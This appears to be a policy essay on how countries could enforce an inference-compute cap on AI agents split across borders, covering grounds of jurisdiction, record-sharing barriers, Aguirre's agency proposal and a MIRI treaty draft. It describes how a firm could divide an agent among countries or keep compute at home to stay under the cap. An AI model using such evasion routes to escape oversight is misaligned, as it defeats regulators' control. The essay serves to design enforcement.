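Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, mainly from customs records, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI survey of large clusters put about three-quarters in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. The methods differ, so the lower Chinese figure doesn't necessarily mean China's share has shrunk.

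That leaves about 18% for all other countries. If the same proportions apply to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, those countries have about 3.6 million. An agent running at 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times Aguirre's cap, needs 500,000. So if the United States and China both had a cap, the other countries would have enough chips for about seven such agents, though those chips are scattered among many data centers and mostly busy with other work. If only the United States had a cap, the chips in China could support another four.

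US companies own some of the chips in other countries, so a US cap that also applied to those companies abroad would cover part of the 18%.

### Five grounds of jurisdiction

A ground of jurisdiction is the fact that brings an activity under a country's law. At least five could apply to a split agent.

#### Where the chips are

Each country can regulate the chips on its own territory. Officials can inspect a local data center and fine its operator, whoever the customer is. Malaysia took this approach when it introduced permits for shipping US-origin AI chips, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

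A cap that applies only to computing inside a country's borders does not cover computing abroad. An operator can move part of an agent abroad with little more than a copy of the model and a new contract to rent servers.

#### Where the provider is based

A country can also regulate its own companies wherever their machines are. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, US investigators with a valid order can obtain records that a US provider controls, even if the provider stores them abroad. An inference cap that worked the same way would cover the foreign data centers of the big US cloud providers, but not those of foreign competitors.

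A country may have many AI companies and little production, or the reverse. In their *AI supply chain country report* (2026), Liu and Turobov link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production on Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself.

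#### Where the customer has its headquarters

A rule based on where the customer or its parent is headquartered applies whichever provider the customer uses, which makes it a natural basis for adding together the customer's shares at different providers. The US rule of November 2026 is based on headquarters, and the Bureau of Industry and Security applies it to data centers "wherever located".

A country that caps only its own companies does not limit firms based elsewhere. The US rule covers foreign firms too, but only because the Bureau can restrict the chips they rent. A firm could also move its real headquarters to an uncapped country, which is expensive for a large company but fairly easy for a new one.

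#### Whose technology the chips contain

Under the US foreign direct product rules, an item made entirely abroad can need a US license if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on US equipment. These rules cover nearly the whole AI chip market. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

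The main exception is chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies, over which the United States has little practical control. Export law also applies only when someone ships or transfers a chip, not each time the chip performs an operation. The 2026 rule partly addresses this limit by requiring a data center to get a license if it later takes on certain customers. A government could similarly write an inference cap into licenses.

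#### Where the outputs are used

The EU AI Act applies to companies outside the Union that provide or use an AI system if its output is used in the Union. Aguirre also bases jurisdiction on place of use for some of his lower risk tiers, in which a developer needs approval from "national authorities wherever the model can be used".

This ground applies wherever the chips are, as long as the operator wants customers in the country. It doesn't cover an agent whose results the operator uses only internally, for example to design products or plan investments. Collecting a fine is also difficult if the operator has no staff or property in the country, although the authorities could still ban local businesses from buying from it.

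### One agent, five grounds

Suppose a firm has its headquarters in country W, which has no cap, and runs its orchestrator there at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It rents 7 × 10^19 from a provider in X and 6 × 10^19 from another provider in Y, and it sells the results to users in Z. The whole agent runs at 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. X, Y and Z each limit a whole agent to 10^20, as does T, the country whose technology is in all the chips.

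| Ground | Who can act | Computing the ground covers (FLOP/s) | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | X and Y | 7 × 10^19 in X, 6 × 10^19 in Y | Neither has the other's records |
| Provider's home | X and Y | The same | The same |
| Customer's headquarters | W | 1.5 × 10^20 | W has no cap |
| Technology in the chips | T | 1.5 × 10^20 | The records are in three other countries |
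| Use of the outputs | Z | 1.5 × 10^20 | The records are in three other countries |

Four of the five grounds give some capped country authority over at least part of the agent, and X and Y may be able to apply their caps to all of it. The share in X takes instructions from the orchestrator, which has read the results from Y, so after the first few exchanges the outputs in X depend on computation in all three places. All of that computation counts under Aguirre's definition. X could order its provider to stop, but X's regulator would know only that a foreign customer was running at 70% of the cap.

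If both providers had their headquarters in X, the regulator there could add 7 × 10^19 and 6 × 10^19 from its own companies' records and find the breach without asking anyone. The United States would often be in this position, because many large cloud providers are American. If X and Y had per-provider caps instead, the agent would be legal in both countries even if regulators had perfect records.

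If W had enough chips, the firm could respond by moving everything there, and X and Y would no longer have grounds to act. T could still refuse to license more chips for W, and Z could still keep the product out of its market.

### Records that stop at the border

To add the shares together, X and Y need to exchange records and recognize the same customer. Even a government that wants to cooperate can lack the basic data. In December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that the country was struggling to enforce the new US rules because it lacked proper records of who the chip customers were. Malaysia has asked the United States for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

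China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the difference as a possible sign of smuggling. Split agents are harder to find by comparing two countries' records. A shipment should appear in both countries' customs data, so a mismatch stands out, but an agent's rentals in two countries are separate transactions, so nothing is missing from either country's records.

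Several kinds of law make the exchange difficult:

- Data protection covers people, so a company's total FLOP/s is not personal data, but the names of its directors and beneficial owners are. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign authority's order to hand over such data is generally enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. A US cloud company with customer records in Ireland could thus face a US order to disclose them and a European rule against complying.
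- Secrecy laws protect businesses. Switzerland is known for bank secrecy, but its criminal code also punishes revealing a company's business secrets to a foreign authority, whatever the industry. A country that wanted to attract AI operators could adopt a similar law for computing records.
- National-security laws may prohibit disclosure altogether. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency. Between intelligence services, the receiving agency usually may not pass information on without the sender's permission, so X might learn about the share in Y and be unable to tell Z.

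Countries have overcome such barriers before, in the case of bank secrecy. In 2010 the United States passed FATCA, a law that put a 30% tax on certain US payments to foreign banks unless they reported accounts held by Americans. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, then developed a common standard, and more than 100 jurisdictions now exchange account information automatically. But the United States never adopted that standard, and account balances are less sensitive than a record of when a government or a major AI company is using its chips.

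Regulators in X and Y could use the private matching or hourly ranges described earlier to establish that a customer appears in both countries without sharing all their records.

### Aguirre's agency

Aguirre's example in *Keep the Future Human* begins with the United States alone. The US government first asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. The chip criterion is too narrow if taken literally, since TSMC makes most leading chips in Taiwan, so a statute would need something closer to the foreign direct product rules. This first step does not limit inference, and Aguirre suggests that the United States could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow.

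The United States, China and any other countries that can make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hardware operators would report their computation to a national agency and to the international one. The international agency would agree with member countries on legally binding limits, which it could lower as algorithms improved. Members could get technical help managing their AI systems, and they would restrict exports of high-end hardware to nonmembers.

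Double reporting addresses the main weakness in the example. If X and Y belonged to the agency and W did not, the agency could still add 7 × 10^19 and 6 × 10^19 to get 1.3 × 10^20, provided the reports identified the customer. Aguirre's outline mentions reports on hardware but not on customers, so a treaty would have to add customer reports.

The firm could respond by keeping more of the agent at home. With 8 × 10^19 in W, 4 × 10^19 in X and 3 × 10^19 in Y, the agent would run at the same speed, but the agency would find only 7 × 10^19. If a firm stays under the cap inside the agreement, its total can exceed the cap only by as much as it can run outside. Export controls on non-members matter because they reduce that amount.

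### The MIRI researchers' agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, have drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims to stop the development of more capable AI, not to slow existing systems. The United States and China would lead the coalition and could each veto its decisions.

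| Activity | Threshold | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any other training | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Keeping chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

None of these thresholds limits inference. The treaty's technical body could restrict how many operations per second chips perform, but mainly to ensure that a facility approved for inference was not secretly training a model.

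The chip-tracking system would still be very useful for enforcing an inference cap. Within 120 days, each country would have to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Companies could keep owning their chips and use them remotely. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher, one of the drafters, guessed that only about three factories make the main processors for AI chips.

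Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. An operator using only clusters too small to declare would need more than 6,000 of them to reach Aguirre's cap. This would probably still break the rules, because the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". On a plain reading, that wording covers separate sites running one agent, whereas the US rule on linked data centers probably does not.

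The chips are easiest to find when a share is large, which is also when finding them matters most. The drafters think intelligence services could probably locate data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. A share of 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 50,000 H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic and would be hard to hide, but a share of 10^17 FLOP/s takes only about 50.

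The firm in W could still rent from X and Y under this treaty. The draft would normally deny chip sales to countries that don't join, but it would let their companies use monitored chips remotely. The drafters mention banning these rentals, and even access through APIs, as a further step.

The draft also covers research divided among countries, such as when a company in one country hires someone in a second who operates chips in a third. It makes each country responsible for stopping its own part, including hosting and supplying chips. An inference treaty could copy this by forbidding members from hosting any part of an agent whose total inference exceeds the cap.

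Monitors would still have to work out which jobs belong together. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. The conference version adds that controls on inference would need more invasive measures, which would become necessary once someone had trained a model capable of catastrophic harm.

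Confidentiality would also be a problem, because the draft requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets but also to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A French or Indian cloud company might object to both governments having its records. Military and intelligence data centers could get less intrusive checks, which would make the treaty easier for countries to accept but would also make cheating easier.

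### Pressure from one country

A country with enough leverage can act without a treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its November rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower standing in the US export-control system. Companies involved could lose access to US exports.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works. Malaysia adopted its chip permits in 2025 under US pressure, and in October 2026 it announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers falsely declared as electrical components. After the November rule appeared, the government said that data centers in Malaysia must comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their association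 with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

These are the clearest recent moves toward common rules, but they govern who may obtain chips, not how fast an agent may run. The intercepted shipment is tiny compared with the $3 billion that may have passed through Malaysia in the two previous years. The United States could hardly punish other countries for tolerating fast agents while it had no cap of its own.

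### Reasons for countries to hold out

Hosting AI is profitable. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to CNA. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how Gulf states are using energy and capital to attract developers. If most countries had a cap, the few without one could charge more for computing, so each country that adopted a cap would make it more tempting for the rest to stay out.

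The usual reply is that a data center is of little use without new chips. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the November rule could end Southeast Asia's data-center boom, which helps explain why governments there responded so quickly. The MIRI researchers similarly expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could get nearly every other country to join by offering access to chips and threatening sanctions. This argument is plausible for small countries that depend on imported chips, but less convincing for China, whose membership both international proposals need from the start.

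Sovereignty is a more basic objection. In its statement, Singapore expressed respect for other countries' laws but did not promise to enforce them. Many governments would resent a limit that Washington and Beijing had chosen. A supplier can answer that nobody has a right to its chips and that it may attach conditions to a sale, but this answer is weaker when there is no other supplier. Sharing decisions more widely would make a treaty fairer, though the MIRI draft gives few countries a veto so that the coalition can act quickly.

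#### Chips beyond anyone's control

Export controls are less effective if uncapped countries can buy good chips elsewhere, which at present they mostly can't. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. But the market is so large that even a small share can be enough to run a few large agents.

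The advantage may not last. In an April paper on hardware, Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies dominate chip-making is closing, and that it may last only about as long as it takes to build reliable meters into chips. Ansari also finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed.

Chips already in place are another difficulty. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Together they can perform about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 13 times Aguirre's cap. Even with the low estimate of 290,000, the total would be almost six times the cap.

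One reply is that old chips wear out and new ones soon outnumber them. Stanford HAI estimates that world AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, today's stock would be under a tenth of the total in two years. The MIRI researchers reject this argument because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so they want governments to track down old chips too. A lower inference cap strengthens their point, because the same chips could run more agents at the limit. With a cap of 10^18 FLOP/s, the smuggled chips alone could run 1,300 such agents.
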